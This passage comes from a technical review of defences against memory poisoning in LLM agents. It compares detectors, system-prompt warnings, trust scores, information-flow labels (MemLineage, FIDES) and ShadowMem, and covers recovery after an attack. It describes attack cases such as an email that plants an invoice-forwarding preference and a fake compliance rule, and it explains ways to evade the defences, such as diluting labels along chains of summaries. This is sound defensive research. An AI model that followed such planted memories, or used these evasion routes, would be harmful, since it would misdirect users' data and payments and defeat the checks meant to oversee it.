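P(poisoned | flagged) = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

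Dash and colleagues tested four existing defences on MPBench's memory attacks. PromptArmor, which asks a language model to look for prompt injections, had one of the best results. It detected 67.67% of the attacks and flagged 1% of the harmless cases. If half the items were poisoned, about 99% of those it flagged would be poisoned.

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 items and 10 of them are poisoned. At the same rates, PromptArmor would flag about 7 of the 10 and miss the other 3. It would also flag about 100 harmless items, so only 6% of the flagged items would be poisoned. With a false-positive rate of 4.3%, the screen would flag about 430 harmless items, so even if it caught all 10 poisoned items, they would make up only 2% of those flagged.

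The harm from false alarms depends on how the system handles flagged items. If it discards them, the agent loses hundreds of memories it should have kept, and the user may never learn why. If it asks the user to review them, the user will see so many harmless items that they may start approving everything.

### Screening content before the agent reads it

MPBench's results differ sharply by type of attack. The table separates attacks with recognisable signs (commands, conditional commands and repeated claims) from those that look like ordinary content (false facts, false accounts of past tasks and malicious steps in a skill).

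| Defence | False-positive rate | Detection, recognisable signs | Detection, ordinary-looking content |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained on memory attacks | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
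| PromptArmor, adapted | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

No defence detected even half of the ordinary-looking attacks. Before retraining, DataFilter and CommandSans flagged harmless cases more often than they flagged these attacks.

Retraining raised PIGuard's detection of ordinary-looking attacks from 18% to 47% and cut CommandSans's false-positive rate from 45% to about 9%. Dash and colleagues say that retraining did not meaningfully improve detection, and conclude that the weakness is structural. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because the results show that these attacks have some detectable features, at least within one benchmark. However, a retrained detector may have learned how MPBench's attacks are written instead of what makes a record dangerous. The retrained PIGuard also had a false-positive rate of 5.33%, which would be a serious problem at realistic rates of poisoning.

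Torres and colleagues found a similar result with two versions of their GhostWriter emails, one that gives orders and one that states false facts or makes polite requests. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, detected 85% of the emails that gave orders and 6% of the others. DataFilter detected none of either version.

The sleeper memory study had better results with a document scanner, a language model that tries to find and remove the attacker's text in a document. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, the best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the text. But the attack in that study always includes an instruction to save something, which a scanner can look for, and the invoice email contains no such instruction.

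#### Activation probes

Another approach is to look for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes a document. Pulipaka and colleagues averaged these over each document and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell poisoned documents from clean ones. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

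Probes that used a single layer of the model scored between 0.93 and 0.99 across six models, and as few as 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95. The signal was strongest in the middle and later layers, which suggests that the probes detected how the model interpreted the attack, not only its wording.

A probe with an AUROC as high as these can still miss many poisoned documents. If the probe's scores for clean and poisoned documents follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 that is set to flag 1% of clean documents will detect only half of the poisoned ones. A probe also requires access to the model's activations, which a company that uses a model through an online service usually doesn't have.

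Probes did not transfer easily between models either. They scored close to chance (0.48 to 0.54) with a simple method of matching one model's activations to another's, and 0.74 to 0.85 with a better method. The probes learned from documents containing the study's own attack, so their scores don't measure how well they would work against a plain false statement.

#### Screens in the wrong place

Leong tested six defences on nine open-weight models, with 40 attack runs for each combination of model and defence. The attack used the fake compliance rule that tells an agent to forward outgoing email. Two of the defences filtered the user's message, one by removing text that seemed irrelevant and the other by looking for signs of an injection. Neither could have worked, because the fake rule arrived in a document that the agent retrieved.

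Two others did check retrieved documents. One was a classifier built from only 60 examples, which had classified all 12 held-out test examples correctly but did not stop the fake rule. The other was a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which let a document through whenever it timed out or gave an unreadable answer. The attack succeeded in 88.9% of runs with any of these four defences and in 88.6% without a defence.

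These failures are stronger evidence against those particular detectors than against screening documents in general, since three frontier models acting as judges flagged the same fake rule. Such a rule is also more suspicious than a false statement about a tool.

### Telling the model what not to save

A developer can also ask the agent's own model to do the screening. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four ways to do this on assistants that write their own memories. The simplest was a warning in the system prompt not to form memories from instructions in external content. The second used an automated method called GEPA to rewrite that warning repeatedly until it resisted more attacks. The third put markers around all external text to label it untrusted and added a strict reminder not to save memories from it. The fourth combined the simple warning with the markers.

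They tested each defence against the original attack and against an adaptive one, which they produced by repeating the automated search with the defence in place. The table gives write rates for goals about what the assistant says or believes. Each pair shows the rate for the original attack, then the rate for the adaptive one.

| Model | No defence | Simple warning | Optimised warning | Marked text | Simple warning and marked text |
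|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
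| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

The simple warning stopped every attack on Gemini but barely protected GPT-5.4. The optimised warning kept write rates at or below 6.2% on every model under the original attack. Under the adaptive attack, Kimi-K2.6's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% and DeepSeek's from 0.4% to 25.2%. (The 25.2% is from the paper's results table; the figure in its text is 21.8%.) For goals about an agent's actions, Kimi's rate with the same warning rose from 2.5% to 37.5%.

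No defence was best for every model. Marking external text worked well on Kimi, where the optimised warning failed, but it did little for DeepSeek. If a developer picked the best of the four defences for each model, the stronger of the two attacks would succeed in at most 3.4% of cases on five models and in 25.2% on DeepSeek. That is a large improvement, but the developer would have to test every model separately and probably retest after each update.

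Attackers might be able to exceed those low rates. In several cells the adaptive attack did worse than the original, even though an attacker who knows about the defence could have reused the original. The search evidently did not always find the best available attack, and a longer search might find a better one.

The researchers checked that both kinds of warning still let users save memories by asking directly. A harder case is when a user wants the assistant to remember a deadline from a contract it has just read. A model that follows a strict rule against saving anything from external text would have to refuse.

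Warnings can also target the later action. Leong added four rules to the agent's system prompt, including one against sending email to any address the user had not provided in the current session. The attack still succeeded in 77.8% of runs. The whole reduction came from one model, Qwen-3.5-122B, whose result did not reproduce in a later environment. The rules gave no protection for seven of the nine models, apparently because the attacker's stored rule looked like a compliance requirement and the models gave it priority.

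### Checking a record before saving it

*MemMorph* tested three screens that check every record before it enters the store. Without a screen, three planted records led the agent to choose the risky tool in 78.6% of tasks.

The first screen was a fluency filter based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n words or word fragments w_1 to w_n,

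perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) )

Some attacks use strings generated by an automated search that ignores meaning, and these usually have very high perplexity. The perplexity filter rejected any record with a higher perplexity than 95% of the ordinary records. The classifier was a small model trained to separate harmful prompts from safe ones, and its training data included none of the tested attacks. The auditor was GPT-4o-mini, instructed to look for made-up facts, an unusual tone, disguised instructions and language steering the agent towards a particular tool.

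| Screen | False-positive rate | MemMorph | PoisonedRAG | Automated search for strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency filter | 4.7% | 65.8% | 38.6% | 12.4% |
| Classifier | 3.9% | 69.8% | 29.4% | 21.3% |
| Model auditor | 4.3% | 54.9% | 22.7% | 16.7% |

The last three columns show how often each attack still succeeded. The fluency filter worked well against meaningless strings but poorly against MemMorph, whose search had already rejected drafts with high perplexity. The attack and the filter both used GPT-2 to measure perplexity, so the attacker had in effect prepared for this filter.

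The auditor did best because it assessed the records' claims, but it could not look up whether a diagnostic tool really hangs when memory is low. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model, and a current one with access to the tool's documentation might do much better.

Planting several records also helps the attacker, because a screen has to stop all of them to remove the attack completely. If an attacker planted three records and a screen stopped each with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, it would stop all three only 22% of the time. A single surviving record might be less persuasive than three, but it would still be in the store.

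### When a trust score measures confidence

Sunil and colleagues gave every candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1 instead of using a yes-or-no check. The score depended on whether the agent's code was safe and relevant to the question, whether its answer was correct, and whether known attack phrases appeared, such as an instruction to use one patient's record in place of another's. The system stored only records with high scores. They tested this on the health-record agent with 101 malicious queries, using the same model to run the agent and to judge its output.

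With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate records. Their average score was 0.28 and none exceeded 0.4. Storing nothing kept poison out of the memory, but the agent also lost the benefit of having one.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system stored 82 of 151 candidates and gave each a perfect trust score of 1.0. Of those 82, 54 (about two-thirds) were poisoned. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the system had become a "confidence filter", because the model gave perfect scores to attacks that included a plausible justification.

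We can't determine from either run where a better threshold would lie. No threshold could have separated the good records from the bad in the Gemini run, because both had the same score. The scoring also compared answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which a hospital's agent wouldn't have when a doctor asks a new question. Both models are much older than the current generation, so the error rates may not carry over, but any system that lets a model certify its own output is open to this kind of failure.

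### Security and usefulness in AM-Sentry

Torres and colleagues measured how well their defence, AM-Sentry, protects an agent and how much it reduces the agent's usefulness. AM-Sentry has three policies for saving memories, each stricter than the last, and an optional screen for memories the agent recalls.

The loosest policy asks a language model only whether a record is likely to be useful. The middle policy asks for four scores between 0 and 1: how identifiable and trusted the origin is (o), how reliable the information is (r), what type of record it is (t, highest for instructions and lowest for facts), and how useful it will be (u). A program then computes

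usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

and saves the record only if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction in an untrusted email has t = 1 and o = 0.2, so its vulnerability is 0.8 and the policy rejects it. If the judge treats the claim in the invoice email as a preference, t is 0.5 and its vulnerability is only 0.4. Whether the policy saves it then depends on how useful it seems. The formula treats orders as the main danger, so false statements are more likely to pass.

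Under the strictest policy, a model scores each record on seven items, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour harmfully, whether it affects sensitive data, and whether it contradicts other memories. A poor score on potential harm leads to immediate rejection. If the record passes, a second model checks the scores and the information about the record's source for signs that an attacker's text manipulated the first model. The second model doesn't receive the text itself, which makes it harder to manipulate.

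The researchers tested these policies on GhostWriter's polite, factual emails, the version that was hardest to detect. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of them. The middle policy still admitted 70–84% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The strictest policy's results depended on which model was the judge. It admitted about 15% on average with Gemini, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B.

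The screen at recall drops a memory if it is irrelevant to the request, contradicts trusted information, or contains a directive or unverifiable claim from an untrusted source. Adding this screen to the strictest policy brought the average attack success rate below 12% with the three stronger models and to 20% with Llama.

To measure usefulness, the researchers asked the agents to recall facts from their simulated working week and carry out tasks. The test included changes such as extended deadlines, so an agent that refused every update would have done badly. The researchers scored answer quality from 0 to 1 by overlap with a reference answer. For A-MEM, the memory system they discuss in most detail, either the strictest policy or the screen at recall lowered this score by 0.01 to 0.04. Tool accuracy changed little. The losses were larger with Llama, which rejected legitimate memories along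 with malicious ones.

This is the most encouraging trade-off in these studies, but it comes from a small, custom test. The average loss of 0.04 could come from slightly worse answers everywhere or from losing a few important facts. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights in the formulas by intuition and did not test attackers who know about the defence. Kimi's results under the optimised warning show how much such knowledge can matter.

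### Checking records when the agent recalls them

A screen at recall can catch poison that an earlier screen missed, but it shouldn't rely on the earlier screen's judgement. Sunil and colleagues lowered each record's trust score as it aged and excluded records that fell below a threshold. When they simulated this on the records Gemini had stored, a threshold of 0.5 excluded none of the 54 poisoned ones, because all of them had started with a score of 1.0. With more time, the falling scores would exclude them, but also correct records of the same age.

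A-MemGuard, a defence published in 2025, compares memories with each other instead of scoring each one alone. Torres and colleagues describe it as looking for a consensus among related memories and treating any memory that departs from it as anomalous. In MINJA's attack on the health-record agent, for instance, most past examples might lead to patient A's records while one leads to patient B's. The comparison could expose that example even if nothing in its wording looked suspicious.

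Torres and colleagues object that this does not work for memory systems that store facts, because facts contain no lines of reasoning to compare. For example, the invoice preference may be the only record about where invoices should go, so there is no other record to compare it with. Sunil and colleagues also object that A-MemGuard needs direct access to the memory system, which a developer who uses an agent through a closed service may not have.

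Comparison also fails if the attacker controls enough of the records. Suppose an agent draws a conclusion from each of k retrieved records separately and then takes a vote. If at most m of the records are poisoned, the attacker cannot have changed the winner as long as

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2m

because each poisoned record can take at most one vote from the right answer and give one to a wrong answer. With five records and one of them poisoned, a vote of 4 to 1 is safe but 3 to 2 is not. In the MemoryGraft experiment, about two of every four retrieved examples came from the attacker, and no vote among four records can meet the condition when two may be poisoned. The guarantee also covers only the outcome of the vote. It depends on a reliable limit on m, and it does not stop the poison from being stored or make the honest records correct.

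The bluntest defence is to block recall altogether, which Leong did by removing the tool that reads stored memories and leaving only one that lists their names. This was the only one of the six defences that worked, and it reduced the attack's success to zero on eight of the nine models. On the ninth, QwQ-32B, the attack went from never succeeding to succeeding every time, because the model searched the document collection again and found the fake rule there. This result did not reproduce after a restart. In a further test on Amazon Bedrock, three models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI also found the rule by searching the documents again, and the attack succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs.

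Leong reports that agents still attempted the legitimate task in every run without an attack, even with recall blocked. That task was to draft an email with no earlier sessions to remember, so the test could not have detected the defence's main drawback, that the agent can no longer use what it has stored.

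## Defences that track a memory's origin and limit what it can authorise

Instead of blocking recall, which takes away the agent's memory, a defence can let the agent recall everything but limit what each record can justify. A program outside the model labels every memory with its origin, copies the label to any summary or new record based on it, and checks the labels before a risky tool call. For example, the program can enforce a rule that a supplier's email cannot decide where invoices go, without judging whether the claim in the email is true.

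### The invoice example with labels

On Monday the mailbox tool returns the supplier's email, and the program labels the text "external" regardless of its content. The memory writer turns the email's claim into a note that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a second address. Because the email was in the context when the model wrote the note, the program also labels the note "external" and stores a link to the email.

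Two weeks later, the user asks the agent to send a customer the March invoice. The retriever returns the note with its label, and the agent proposes two emails, one to the customer and one to the second address. The program allows only the user or the user's address book to supply the recipient of an invoice. The customer's address meets this rule, but the second address comes only from the external note, so the program blocks that email or asks the user to confirm it. If the memory writer later saves an account of the session, the account gets the external label too.

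The same rule can protect payments. If the email had planted a new bank account number for the supplier, the agent could still recall the number and tell it to the user. But it could not pay into that account unless the same number came from the user or a trusted bill.

### What information-flow control guarantees within a session

This approach comes from information-flow control, an older technique in computer security that labels data and restricts where it can go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the labels usually describe integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public or secret). When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label. If 0 means trusted and 1 means untrusted, then

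integrity(a combined with b) = max(integrity(a), integrity(b))

A policy can then forbid certain tool calls, such as a payment to an account number with an untrusted label.

If the planning model reads an untrusted email, every later step becomes untrusted and the agent can do little. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) and a similar system, FIDES, avoid this with the "Dual LLM" pattern, which keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts a value such as the amount due. The planning model can pass that value to a tool without reading it.

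Within a session, this prevents the wording of an email from changing the plan, and the program enforces its policy even if the email manipulates the second model's output. The guarantee depends on correct labels and a sensible policy, and the extracted amount can still be wrong. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that FIDES completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely, with a modest loss of usefulness.

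Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, point out that FIDES erases its labels when a planning run ends. Monday's note would therefore come back in a later session without a label. If the system then loaded it into the planner's prompt as a user preference, the attacker's claim would reach the one model the design is meant to protect. To prevent this, the system has to save the label with the record, restore it at retrieval, and keep untrusted memories away from the planner, just as it does untrusted emails.

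### Labelling whole sessions

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested a simple version of persistent labels on a simulated email assistant. Their policy has four rules:

1. A session becomes tainted when the agent reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. It stays tainted until it ends.
3. Every memory inherits the state of the session at the moment the agent writes it.
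4. The program blocks all sending tools in a tainted session.

A short proof shows that this works. For the attack to succeed, the agent must send data by email in a session that has retrieved the planted record. The agent wrote that record after reading the inbox, so the record is tainted. Retrieving it taints the later session, so the program blocks the email.

In the attack, an email plants an instruction to send the attacker any message in which the user discusses a sensitive topic, such as tax or health. The user raises the topic after 100 harmless sessions. An automated search revised the email for up to 40 rounds against each combination of topic, memory system and defence, so each defence faced attacks tailored to it. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attack success covers all the memory systems the defence applies to, and task success is averaged over seven kinds of task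 with a searchable conversation history.

| Defence | Attack success | Average task success | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 99% | |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5–10% | 89% | Reliably recall its own earlier suggestions |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 0–5% | 71% | Remember anything from such a session |
| Cut each saved item to 80 characters | 20–85% | 89% | No single kind of task |
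| Label sessions and block sending | 0% | 71% | Reply after reading the inbox |

The two defences that score 71% suit different users. Someone who wants an assistant to write replies could accept one that does not retain what it read in the inbox, but not one that cannot send them. The labelling policy blocks a reply even when the user has dictated its full text. Das and colleagues found that saving nothing after reading the inbox worked best for users who mainly need recall, and saving only the user's messages worked best for users who send a lot of email.

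The labelling policy may cause more tasks to fail than the table shows. The four rules should also block one of the seven kinds of task, which combines inbox content with older memories in a reply. But an average of 71% allows for only two complete failures, and the paper reports that two other kinds of task failed.

### How everything becomes untrusted

Labels on whole sessions also spread. Suppose a share q of sessions read outside content, a share f of stored records is already tainted, and each session retrieves k records at random. Then

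P(session becomes tainted) = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − f)^k

With q = 10% and k = 5, a store in which 5% of records are tainted taints 30% of sessions. Those sessions write more tainted records. Once 30% of the store is tainted, 85% of sessions are too, and in this model the share of tainted sessions keeps rising towards 100%. It would rise faster for an assistant that reads the inbox every morning. Real retrieval isn't random, so memories that have little to do with email could stay clean for longer.

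An operator could slow this by checking records and marking some as trusted again, but an attacker could then target that check. The other option is to attach labels to individual records and tool arguments, as MemLineage does.

### MemLineage's rules

MemLineage gives each record one of four trust levels: trusted (0), derived from trusted records (1), derived from untrusted ones (2) or external (3). The writer signs the record with a secret key. The signature covers the level, so an attacker who changed the level would invalidate the signature. But a signature only proves who wrote a record, so if the agent summarises a poisoned email, the summary still carries the agent's valid signature.

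The system therefore also stores each record's parents, meaning the records in the context when the agent wrote it. Each parent p has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much it influenced the new record c. A parent passes on its level only if its weight exceeds a threshold, τ:

trust(c) = max over parents p of { trust(p) if w(p, c) > τ, otherwise 0 }

Suppose the invoice note has the user's request as one parent (level 0) and the email as another (level 3). If the email's weight is 0.9 and the threshold τ is 0.3, the note gets level 3. The label then passes down any chain of records in which every link's weight exceeds τ.

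Setting every parent's weight to 1 takes the least computation. This misses no recorded parent, but it labels many harmless records as untrusted. A second language model can score each parent's influence instead. Ouyang and Hou also describe a method that uses the model's internal attention values, but they haven't tested it, and it requires an open model.

Before a sensitive tool call, a gate checks the labels of the memories that mention the call's arguments and the rules for which sources can supply each argument. Depending on the settings, it can block the call, ask the user, or remove the untrusted memories and let the agent try again. It can also replace an argument with a trusted source's value, such as replacing an attacker's account number with the one on a trusted bill.

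### What the MemLineage tests measured

The main tests used three scripted attacks, all of which succeeded when there was no defence. Signatures alone stopped only the attack that came from an unregistered writer, while MemLineage stopped all three and allowed four harmless tasks. The tests did not use a language model, so the results confirm that the rules work as designed but do not estimate how often a real attack would succeed.

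In the same tests, a simulated version of blocking recall also stopped all three attacks, but it failed all four harmless tasks. Leong's experiment could not detect this drawback.

Ouyang and Hou built 13 cases in which trusted and untrusted text appeared in the same context before a sensitive action. A rule that labelled the context as a whole let the agent complete none of the actions the user wanted. A rule that checked each argument separately let it complete nine and still blocked every value the attacker supplied.

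MemLineage was also tested on live models against a two-session attack, in which the agent summarised an outside document and recalled the summary later. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-codex made the harmful call in 5 of 20 runs (25%) and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10 (20%). With MemLineage, neither model made the call, but with so few runs, their true rates under the defence could still be as high as 16% and 28%.

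The researchers tested MemLineage on six banking cases from AgentDojo, using an agent set up to trust instructions in tool results. The attack succeeded in all six cases without a defence and in none with MemLineage. The agent completed the user's task in two cases when the gate only blocked calls, and in four when the gate replaced the attacker's values with the correct payment details. Each case fits within a single session, so the test covers the gate but not the links between memories. The correct details came from the benchmark's own answers rather than from a trusted source such as a bank's invoice records, which a company would have to build and label itself.

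The defence adds little computing time. Writing a record took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved records took about 0.7 milliseconds. These times exclude the second language model, which would add a call for every write.

### When labels disappear

Labels that don't spread to everything can also fail to spread far enough. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that gives the first link in a chain a weight of 0.9 and becomes less confident with each rewriting, so that the weight of link K is

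w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

The fourth link has a weight of 0.31 and the fifth 0.22. With τ = 0.3, the gate would block an action based on the fourth summary of a poisoned email but allow one based on the fifth, because a record with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted. A lower threshold would fix this chain but label more harmless records as untrusted.

An attacker who knows the design could try to lower a parent's weight or get the agent to save text without recording its parent. Both attacks worked in scripted tests with the default settings. Stricter settings stopped them, but the rule that a record without parents can't justify a sensitive action also blocked an instruction the user had saved directly. The proof by Das and colleagues has the same gap because it doesn't cover an agent that saves tainted content as an untainted record.

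An origin label can also mislead even when it is preserved. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which agents' notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. Such a note would be correctly labelled "user" but would omit the user's doubt. The requests in "Summarize with AI" links and the false remarks in MINJA would also be labelled "user". In a shared store, the label has to identify which user wrote a record, and the system has to limit whose tasks the record can affect.

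### False facts that stay within the agent's permissions

In the server example, a false record about the diagnostic tool leads the agent to shut down the server the user asked about. The shutdown call's only argument is the server's name, which came from the user. MemLineage's gate looks for memories that mention the call's arguments, so it could miss the false record that led to the shutdown.

This is because MemLineage lets the agent pay a trusted bill even when an untrusted note is in the context. That makes it more useful than labels on whole sessions, but it cannot tell whether the note affected the decision to pay. A whole-session label would catch the shutdown, but only if the developer had listed shutdown as a restricted tool. The policy that Das and colleagues tested restricts only tools that send data. Neither system stops the agent from repeating a false claim to the user, because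 a reply needs no special permission.

A developer can add limits that don't depend on the memory. For example, the developer could block the shutdown tool until the agent has inspected the logs, or set a maximum amount for a payment tool. Such limits work whatever persuaded the agent, but the developer has to foresee the dangerous choices. A rule that delays shutdown could also do harm when a process really is deleting data.

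### Asking the user

When fixed rules cannot settle a case, the agent can ask the user to confirm the action. For the invoice, it should show the second address and explain that it came from a supplier's email on Monday. If the agent asked only whether to send the invoice, the user would not know where the address came from, which they need to know to decide.

Ouyang and Hou offer user confirmation as a setting but did not test how people respond to it. It may protect users very little if they approve requests by habit. If a system asked for approval 200 times a month and the user read one request in ten carefully, the user would have about a 10% chance of noticing the one malicious request among them. Asking only about new recipients and account numbers would leave fewer requests to read.

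How much an approval covers also matters. If clicking "yes" marks the stored note as trusted, one careless click authorises the program to copy every future invoice. The program will ask again in April if the approval covers only the March invoice.

### Shadow memory

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, keep safety information in a separate memory that the agent cannot read. Before each action, a small language model updates this shadow memory, m, and then judges the proposed action, a:

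m_t = M(m_{t−1}, s_{t−1})

decision_t = J(a_t | m_t)

Here s_{t−1} is the previous step, M is the model in its role as memory manager, and J is the same model as judge. The system, ShadowMem, is meant to stop attacks whose steps look harmless individually. In one test, an agent finds a confidential strategy document, looks up an outside contact and then emails the document to that person. ShadowMem allowed the first two steps and blocked the third, because its notes recorded that the document was confidential and that the contact worked for a possible competitor.

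The defence reduced the success rate of such attacks from 100% to 8.3% while completing 94.4% of harmless tasks, although the test set had only 18 harmless tasks. Without training, the same model rejected every action. When attackers knew the design and targeted both the manager and the judge, 12.5% of attacks succeeded.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from their threat model, so their results do not show that ShadowMem would stop the invoice attack. ShadowMem might help if its shadow memory lasted between sessions and recorded that the second address came from an email. But a language model also writes the shadow memory, and it could drop that detail just as an ordinary memory writer does. The researchers acknowledge that the agent's behaviour can indirectly influence the shadow memory, so the separation between them is only partial.

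### Recovery after an attack

Links between records also help clean up after an attack. In the invoice example, a program could start at the false preference (record A) and follow the links to the later records that describe forwarding the March and April invoices (B and C).

After finding a planted record's descendants, the system still has to decide what to do with them. Record B, for example, also contains the true and useful fact that the customer received the March invoice. The system could rewrite B from the session log without the forwarding step, or keep it as history but stop the agent from using it as an example. The search also has the same problems as the labels it relies on. Ignoring weak links may miss descendants, while counting every record that was ever in the same context may flag most of the store.

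Skill files need the same links. If the agent has turned its invoicing sessions into a written procedure, the forwarding step can remain in that procedure after A, B and C are deleted. In the skill experiment Lin and colleagues describe, some harm remained even after the researchers removed every descendant.

Rolling the whole memory back to a copy from before the attack doesn't require links between records. But the operator has to know when the attack began, and the agent loses everything it has learned since, which in this case would be at least two weeks of legitimate notes. Lin and colleagues warn that restoring old data can also conflict with a request to erase it.

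Automatic expiry limits how long an undiscovered record can do harm. However, Lin and colleagues note that systems that keep recently or frequently used records may preserve poisoned ones and discard legitimate ones. The invoice preference, for example, would count as used every time the agent sent an invoice. Expiry by age would eventually remove it, but records B and C have later dates and would outlast it unless derived records inherited the date of their oldest untrusted source.

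When an operator deletes a record, MemLineage adds a signed marker with the reason for the deletion and keeps the original entry in a tamper-evident log, so an attacker cannot remove the evidence unnoticed. The marker identifies only that record, so the operator still has to find any records derived from it.

Some traces lie outside the memory store. Besides the original email, they may include saved copies of the model's internal state, which some systems keep to avoid processing the same text twice. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which reusing a saved state led to different decisions from recomputing it from the same visible text, because the saved state carried information from its original context. An operator who deletes the poisoned text would therefore also have to discard any saved state that the model computed while the text was in its context.
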